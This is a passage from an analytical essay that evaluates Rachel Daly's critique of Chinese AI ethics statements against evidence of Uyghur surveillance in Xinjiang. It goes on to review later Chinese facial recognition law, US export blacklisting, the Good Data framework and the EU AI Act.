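The app could not show how often a flag led to detention, but a leaked spreadsheet from Aksu prefecture, in western Xinjiang, provides better evidence of the connection. It lists more than 2,000 detainees and the reasons for their detention. In *China: Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang’s Muslims*, Human Rights Watch (2020) concluded that the platform had apparently flagged them before officials sent them to camps. One woman, "Ms. T", was listed for "links to sensitive countries" after four calls in March 2017 from a foreign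 number, which Human Rights Watch called and reached her sister. The stated reason for about a tenth of the detentions was terrorism or extremism, but the authorities did not allege that any of these detainees had committed or plotted violence.

The list came from an anonymous source. Human Rights Watch checked it with Uyghurs abroad, who recognised 18 names as those of immediate family. It also traced 14 of 27 Chinese phone numbers to accounts on the messaging service WeChat, and most of these accounts appeared to belong to Uyghurs from Aksu. These checks make a forgery unlikely. But the list contains only people the authorities detained, so it doesn't show what share of flagged people escaped detention.

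An official who had worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch that arrest quotas led officers to detain people at random, including drunkards and people they considered lazy. Later, tired of the checks, officials asked leading questions and filled in the form to clear the person. Officials could send someone to a camp without a good match to the rules or let a flagged person off, which complicates any account in which an algorithm decides who is sent there.

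### How far Daly's sources can be trusted

Daly's 42 notes draw on fewer independent sources than their number might suggest. Eight cite articles by Mozur, alone or with colleagues, and six cite Leibold. If either had been badly wrong, much of her factual section would have been wrong too. The later tenders, leaked list and interviews mostly support her, and they matter partly because other people obtained them in other ways.

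She also acknowledges the technology's limits. Leibold found human and machine systems that "do not always fit together", poor coordination, and equipment damaged by the dry climate and sabotage. Daly adds that Chinese facial recognition makes errors, particularly in classifying ethnicity, though she gives no source for this. Buckley and Mozur offer some support for the general point that it makes errors. They report that dust and bad lighting hamper the cameras and that, according to a study in a journal linked to the Ministry of Public Security, even the best systems can be accurate in less than 20 per cent of cases. A technician told them that surveillance centres needed hundreds of workers to watch the screens.

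Such failures are evidence against the idea that the state sees everything, and Daly's word "ubiquitous" is too strong for the systems Leibold describes. The failures do less to weaken her charge of oppression, because a false match can still lead to a police visit. The Chinese author Wang Lixiong also told the Times that the aim was to instil fear, which does not depend on every camera working.

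The most authoritative later judgement is the UN human rights office's assessment, published on 31 August 2022 (OHCHR, 2022). IPVM's *Hikvision Pelco cameras pictured in CBS feature on Xinjiang* quotes the office as finding surveillance in the region "highly invasive" and "likely to be discriminatory". In saying "likely", the office is more cautious than Daly, who calls the practice racist outright. China "firmly opposed" the assessment's release, according to The Geneva Observer's *Note verbale on China's position on the "OHCHR Assessment of human rights*.

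### Exports and the American blacklist

Daly warns that technology from the Xinjiang "laboratory" could spread through China and abroad. The spread within China is better documented. She writes that police in other provinces had expressed interest, but in the article she cites, CETC said that Guangdong and Zhejiang were already testing its system. Human Rights Watch later found a January 2020 document for the procurement, worth nearly $43 million, of a platform of the same name in Yinchuan. The city is the capital of Ningxia, which has a large population of Hui, another Muslim minority. It is unclear how the police there used the platform.

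Daly names Ecuador, Zimbabwe, Pakistan and Germany as buyers of Chinese surveillance products, some from companies active in Xinjiang. These sales do not show that any of the buyers sorted people by ethnicity. A case from Malaysia is closer to what she feared. Byler (2021), in *From Xinjiang to Mississippi*, describes auxiliary police at mosque entrances in Kuala Lumpur who wear cameras made by the Chinese company Yitu. The cameras restrict the movements of undocumented Muslim migrants, including Uyghurs who fled China. Byler says the cameras are used for face recognition, but he does not mention ethnic classification.

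Daly's statement that the United States was considering a blacklist of surveillance companies was already out of date when her piece appeared. The Department of Commerce had added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List three weeks earlier, on 7 October 2019, a move to which Beijing objected strongly. The organisations included police bodies in Xinjiang and eight companies, among them Hikvision, Dahua, SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, as Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang* reported.

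The "blacklist" restricted what the companies could buy, but it did not stop them from selling their products. Anyone wanting to export goods under US jurisdiction to a listed organisation would need a licence, which the department would normally refuse, according to EY's *US Bureau of Industry and Security adds 28 Chinese entities* (2019). In April 2020 Amazon took delivery of 1,500 heat-sensing camera systems from Dahua, worth about $10 million.

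Dahua announced in December 2024 that it and its subsidiaries had ended contracts for five projects with local governments in Xinjiang, all dating from 2016 and 2017. Biometric Update's *Dahua distances itself from Xinjiang biometric surveillance by cancelling contracts* links the decision to changing conditions in the world market. Some of the projects were still running at the time, and the authorities may have left the cameras in place after the contracts ended.

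### Byler and "terror capitalism"

Daly argues more broadly that algorithmic oppression also occurs outside the West, citing Xinjiang alongside Safiya Noble's American examples. Byler, who had interviewed hundreds of Uyghurs since 2011, argues that the cases are connected. He calls the system in Xinjiang "terror capitalism". Once the state has labelled a population as potential terrorists, he argues, normal legal protections lapse and companies can profit from both its data and its labour. Technology firms can collect faces, voices and phone histories on a scale they could not elsewhere, while checkpoints and the threat of the camps keep workers from leaving the factories.

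After the US Army adopted a new counter-insurgency manual in 2007, Chinese police theorists studied its approach, which combines gathering intelligence on a whole population with breaking up insurgents' social networks and campaigning for "hearts and minds". They also looked at Western programmes against violent extremism. But Byler traces the camps' emphasis on "thought reform" to Maoist re-education. In his view, American systems, such as the ankle monitors that asylum seekers wear, tend to push people to the margins, whereas the authorities in Xinjiang want to keep Uyghurs under observation and change them.

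Daly notes some of the same links, such as the American chip company Qualcomm's investment in SenseTime, but she doesn't build an explanation on them. Byler's account explains more and is therefore harder to prove. The contracts show that companies profited, but not that profit drove the policy. Buckley and Mozur report that Yengisar county, near Kashgar, had run up about $150 million in undeclared debt and warned of a "huge shortfall" from security spending. The region's leaders told officials to keep spending anyway, because stability "takes priority over everything else". Control seems to have mattered more than money, at least to the officials paying for the security measures.

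## Whether ethics statements or laws restrain the use of AI

Daly's case against the Chinese ethics statements takes up only a few paragraphs of her GISWatch piece. In steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. Article 3 of the Joint Pledge and a clause of the Governance Principles promise fairness.
2. State bodies, companies and academics in China have developed and used facial recognition that singles out Uyghurs, which does not seem to comply with either clause.
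3. Nobody can enforce the clauses.
4. The gap therefore demonstrates the weakness of unenforceable statements, and suggests that ethics washing is not confined to the West.

"Demonstrate" and "suggests" are Daly's own verbs, and she was right to make the second weaker. A promise that people break without consequence is weak, whatever its purpose. To call it ethics washing, a critic also has to know something about why they made it. (Daly cites the fairness clause as Principle 3 of the Governance Principles. It is Principle 2 in New America's translation, but nothing depends on the number.)

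She adds that binding law had not protected the Uyghurs either. Article 4 of the Chinese constitution guarantees the equality of all "nationalities", the official term for ethnic groups, and protects their languages and customs. Article 36 guarantees freedom of religious belief. But Daly explains in a note that Chinese judges may only mention the constitution in their reasoning and cannot base a ruling on it directly. Anyone who wants to enforce a constitutional right in court needs an ordinary law containing the same right.

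In court, these constitutional guarantees do little more than an ethics statement would. One way to judge the laws China has passed since is to ask whether any of them has given Uyghurs a legal means of challenging the police.

### Objections to the argument

Daly wrote four months after the committee issued the Governance Principles, and most of the systems she describes predate them. A statement from June 2019 could not have prevented Urumqi station from installing gates in 2016. At most, her evidence shows that the statements did not quickly end existing practices. Later evidence supports her case, especially the 2022 contract in Hainan for a Hikvision product with Uyghur detection. But that contract shows only that the practice continued, since nothing indicates that Hikvision or the county had signed up to either statement.

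It is also unclear whether the statements apply to the police. The commitments in the Joint Pledge, which New America also translated, come from "enterprises, universities, research institutes, and industry organizations". Article 15 also commits them to follow the law and "relevant state provisions". A company that supplied Uyghur detection to the police could therefore claim to honour Article 15 while breaching Article 3, and the pledge has no rule for such a conflict. The Governance Principles apply more broadly, to everyone involved in AI development, and the principle on shared responsibility covers users as well as developers. Police officers who run a camera system are users in the ordinary sense, so Daly's reading of this text is fair, even though an expert committee could hardly give the police orders.

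The committee's fairness clause is also limited because it calls for eliminating bias through better technology and management, as if discrimination were a defect. A system built to detect Uyghurs sorts people by ethnicity on purpose, so better engineering would only make it more effective. Article 3 of the Joint Pledge applies more directly to such a system, because it would require signatories to avoid discrimination against "specific groups".

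Intent is the hardest thing to establish, because a gap between words and conduct could come from a cynical drafter or from a sincere one whom nobody heeded. The evidence of cynicism is strongest for companies. Megvii, which had a hand in both the Governance Principles and the "Uyghur alarm", also set up its own ethics committee, with a whistleblowing procedure. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, reports in *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021) that one foreign expert listed as a member said he had never joined, which comes close to window dressing.

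There is less evidence that Chinese companies used ethics to avoid regulation. China introduced binding rules on facial data within two years of the statements, so any attempt to prevent legislation failed. Police use largely escaped the new rules, but it is very unlikely that the police needed an industry pledge for that.

### Sincere concern and its limits

Arcesati's explanation is instead that many people in China are genuinely concerned about AI ethics, and that this concern exists alongside mass surveillance and ethnic profiling. In a 2019 survey, over 70 per cent of respondents worried about privacy as facial recognition spread. When users objected to the face-swapping app ZAO that August, regulators told its owner to take corrective action and soon issued rules on labelling deepfakes. She also thinks Chinese scholars sincerely want to make AI beneficial.

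Daly argues that China's leadership sees no contradiction between protecting the majority from harmful AI and using AI against the Uyghurs, whom it regards as a terrorist threat. In its view, security and stability are the highest collective goods and come before privacy or individual rights.

Arcesati's explanation accounts for more than deception does, because it covers a government that both fines companies for privacy violations and buys cameras that pick out Uyghurs. But she relies mainly on official plans and party doctrine, which show how leaders could reconcile the two policies, not how they did. Her explanation also doesn't excuse the statements. An ordinary reader would assume that "specific groups" included Uyghurs, so if the drafters privately made an exception, the promise was misleading even if they meant the rest sincerely.

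Her account is also less hopeful than Daly's. If officials are being hypocritical, enforcement might solve the problem, because a court could hold them to what they wrote. But if they really do put stability first, they will probably write that priority into the law too.

Elettra Bietti, whose account of the word "ethics" Daly has used, warns that attacks on ethics washing can turn into "ethics bashing", in which critics dismiss moral reasoning along with companies' lists of principles. In their essay on Good Data, Daly and colleagues agree that ethics in the broad sense has a lot to contribute, but consider the word too tarnished to be worth reclaiming. In practice, Daly was closer to Bietti's position in 2019. She called the surveillance unethical and wanted campaigners to judge Chinese companies by the published principles, which would make little sense if the principles were worthless.

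### From ethics washing to law washing

In their comparative chapter, Daly and colleagues use the United States to explain why making AI ethics principles legally binding may not be enough. President Trump's executive order of February 2019 was unusual among the documents they studied in having legal force. But it bound federal agencies, and it began a process that pushed them to regulate less. The strongest wording came later, in draft guidance that the White House published for comment in January 2020. It said that agencies should not "needlessly hamper" innovation and "must avoid a precautionary approach", meaning that they should not restrict a technology just because it might prove harmful.

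The authors call this a paradox: agencies had a legal duty not to regulate AI unless it was necessary. But the Food and Drug Administration may have avoided this duty by "clarifying" how its existing rules applied to AI in medical devices. The authors derive the term "law washing" from this case and use it for binding law that does not stop governments and companies from using AI unethically. They conclude that one has to judge a rule's content as well as whether it is binding.

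That is sound advice, but the example does not fit the term "washing" well, which implies pretence. The White House was hardly pretending when it reported on its AI governance work under the heading "Remove Barriers to AI Innovation". A better example would be a law that seems to control a technology but does not restrict its most harmful use.

### Chinese law since 2020

The State Council's 2017 AI plan set a 2025 deadline for an initial system of laws and norms, and on a fairly generous view it was met, although China still has no general AI law. The legislature included one in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. Regulators instead have separate rules for areas such as recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and, since September 2025, the labelling of AI-generated content.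 A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law also put AI ethics into a statute, but without detailed duties.

The four texts below are the most relevant to surveillance or to the promises of 2019.

| Text | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Public security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Information Protection Law (2021) | Companies and state agencies | Regulators and courts; state agencies largely correct themselves | No consent needed for cameras and identification equipment in public places |
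| Facial recognition measures (2025) | Organisations and individuals that decide how to process facial information | Internet regulator, police and other data protection departments | Equipment may go in public places if necessary for public security, with clear signs |
| Ethics review rules (2026) | Universities, research institutes, healthcare providers and companies | Their own ethics committees, under ministry supervision | No known exemption, but police forces are not on the list of those bound |
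| Ethics guidelines (2026) | Nobody directly; guidance for developers, service providers and users | No named enforcer | No known exemption; human oversight where national security is at stake |

Under the Personal Information Protection Law, a face is sensitive information, and a company normally needs a person's separate consent to process it. The law also covers state agencies, but Lee and Zhou, in *FRT Regulation in China*, call the system asymmetric. A company that misuses data can face civil and administrative liability, whereas a state agency faces only administrative liability, which relies on the agencies to correct themselves. In 2022, officials in Henan province misused a Covid health app to stop people from withdrawing money from troubled banks. After a public outcry, those held responsible received administrative and party sanctions.

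Chinese law gave only limited protection to two law professors who challenged facial recognition. Guo Bing sued a safari park in Hangzhou that had imposed face scans on annual pass holders, and in April 2021 an appeal court held the park liable for using his facial data without consent. The court did not accept his broader argument that the scans were illegal in themselves. In 2019, Lao Dongyan objected to a plan for facial recognition in the Beijing metro, arguing that it treated every passenger as a potential criminal. The social media platform Weibo suspended her account. The metro operator postponed the plan for nearly two years, then introduced a voluntary version at several stations. If a prominent professor in Beijing could achieve no more than this, a Uyghur in Urumqi can expect little from the same law.

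The August 2023 draft of the facial recognition measures came closer to dealing with ethnicity. According to Crowell & Moring's *Catch Up Fast*, it would have barred using the technology to analyse a person's race, ethnicity or religion without separate consent, except in emergencies or where national or public security required it. Mendoza (2023), in *China wants to limit facial recognition use, with exceptions*, noted that this left government use for national security unrestricted.

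The final version, translated in CSET's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), has no such clause. Its removal made little difference to the police, who could have relied on the security exception anyway, but it took away an explicit limit on everyone else. Baker McKenzie's *New rules issued to further regulate application of face recognition technology* (2025) attributes the main changes to a wish to avoid excessive restraints and leave room for innovation, but does not discuss the deleted clause.

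The measures also define facial recognition as technology that distinguishes an individual's identity, so they may not cover a camera that labels a passer-by as Uyghur without identifying the person. They may not cover developers either, because they do not apply to research or the training of algorithms, although Baker McKenzie thinks the general data protection rules probably still do. Where the measures apply, the police are among the bodies that check compliance, and their ministry issued the text jointly with the internet regulator.

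The ethics review rules come closest to giving force to the promises of 2019. Ten government departments issued them on a trial basis, and reviewers must consider fairness and justice, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). Most projects go to the organisation's own ethics committee. Outside experts may also have to review riskier ones, such as systems that can influence human behaviour, but Legal 500's examples do not include ethnic classification. A company that wanted to build a new Uyghur alarm would therefore probably first ask its own committee. The committee might not see a problem, because the draft rules also require checks that technology does not undermine the social order led by the Communist Party, according to the summary in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*.

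A national standards committee issued the ethics guidelines on 19 May 2026. Li writes in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that they contain nine principles, including fairness and agile governance, and name algorithmic discrimination as one of six main risks. Li says developers are "required" to follow the principles but mentions no penalty. China Daily reported that the drafters included Alibaba and Huawei. Both companies had worked on software to detect Uyghurs, so the doubts Daly raised in 2019 also apply to this document.

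Law washing describes part of this record well. The safari park had to answer to a court, so the law has some real effect, but the police largely oversee themselves. In April 2026 the internet regulator began a national campaign against unlawful AI, whose targets included missing registrations, poor control of training data and unlabelled content. Chinese officials can truthfully say that they regulate facial recognition, and a foreign audience may take this to mean more than it does, although the security exceptions are public.

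### Good Data

Daly and colleagues propose replacing the language of AI ethics with Good Data, an approach that starts from who holds power over the data. This may help if neither principles nor laws are enough. They argue that an AI system can be accurate, traceable and well governed while the organisation that owns it behaves unethically. They want to ask first whether a system should exist at all, and whether it gives more power to the people who have least. Their proposal has four "pillars", which they do not apply to Xinjiang, so the examples here are only illustrations.

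**Community** means that people should control data about themselves, collectively as well as individually. Uyghurs would then decide whether researchers could compile a database of their faces.

**Rights** covers human rights and those of the natural world. Ethnic facial recognition would fail on equality, privacy and religious freedom. The authors hold that good consequences never satisfy the duty to protect people from persistent surveillance, so the official defence that surveillance has made Xinjiang safer would not change this result.

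**Usability** means that data should be fit for purpose, consensual, fair and transparent. Software that recognised Uyghurs perfectly would still fail the fairness requirement, because the authors want fairness to include addressing the inequality around the system as well as technical measures.

**Politics** means that data should help citizens challenge those in power. Daly and her co-authors consider encryption and online anonymity essential to this. The police platform in Xinjiang, by contrast, treats the use of WhatsApp as a reason for suspicion.

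Good Data explains better than most lists of principles why software that identifies Uyghurs more accurately would be no improvement. It also gives a debatable answer to leaders who say that their society puts stability first. It allows that some moral truths may vary between cultures, but insists on consulting marginalised people about what is good, which in Xinjiang would mean asking the Uyghurs.

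The framework is much less useful as a restraint. Courts cannot enforce its pillars, just as they cannot enforce ethical principles, and people cannot control their data where the state locks them up for what it contains. Daly and her co-authors rely on a mixture of law, technical design, social norms and markets, and expect gradual progress. They also trace many bad practices to neoliberal capitalism. That explanation fits Google better than it fits a police force whose leaders put control before cost.

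### Daly's four recommendations

Daly's GISWatch piece ends with more concrete demands, that China end the mass surveillance of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang and close the camps there. She has no way to make this happen, and no law passed since then requires it.

Her proposal to judge companies and authorities by China's own ethics principles is more practical. It withstands most of the objections above, because a campaigner can hold Megvii to a promise of fairness without proving that the promise was a lie. It also doesn't require a court. Bad publicity has had some effect on companies that sell abroad. Alibaba, for example, publicly disowned its ethnic recognition feature after the press reported it. Police forces have less to lose from bad publicity because they have no foreign customers.

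She also wants other countries to block exports of Chinese surveillance technology that "may have been developed" in Xinjiang. That test is loose, since a company can improve the same software in many places at once. Arcesati's recommendation in MERICS is closer to the American blacklist. She wants the EU to use its export controls to keep European hardware, software and research from being used unethically in China.

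Daly calls for legally enforceable ethical standards everywhere and a worldwide ban on facial recognition. Her later work on law washing shows why the standards would need careful drafting. A ban would be simpler and harder to weaken with exceptions, but it would also end uses that few people object to, such as unlocking a phone. Others have asked for less. Daly and colleagues report that Australia's Human Rights Commission, for example, proposed a legal moratorium until a proper framework was in place.

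As of 2026, there is no worldwide ban on facial recognition, and the Chinese measures of 2025 were written on the assumption that its use will continue. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses. Since February 2025, police in the EU may not use live facial recognition in public places, except to look for certain victims and missing people, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in serious crimes. They may still search recorded footage under certain conditions, and the Act does not apply to national security.

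The Act also prohibits systems that use biometric data to deduce a person's race or religion, again with an exception for some police work. This prohibition is similar to the clause that the Chinese regulator dropped. A shopping centre in Europe could not legally install a Uyghur alarm. A police force might be able to, depending on how the courts interpret the exception and on European laws against discrimination.
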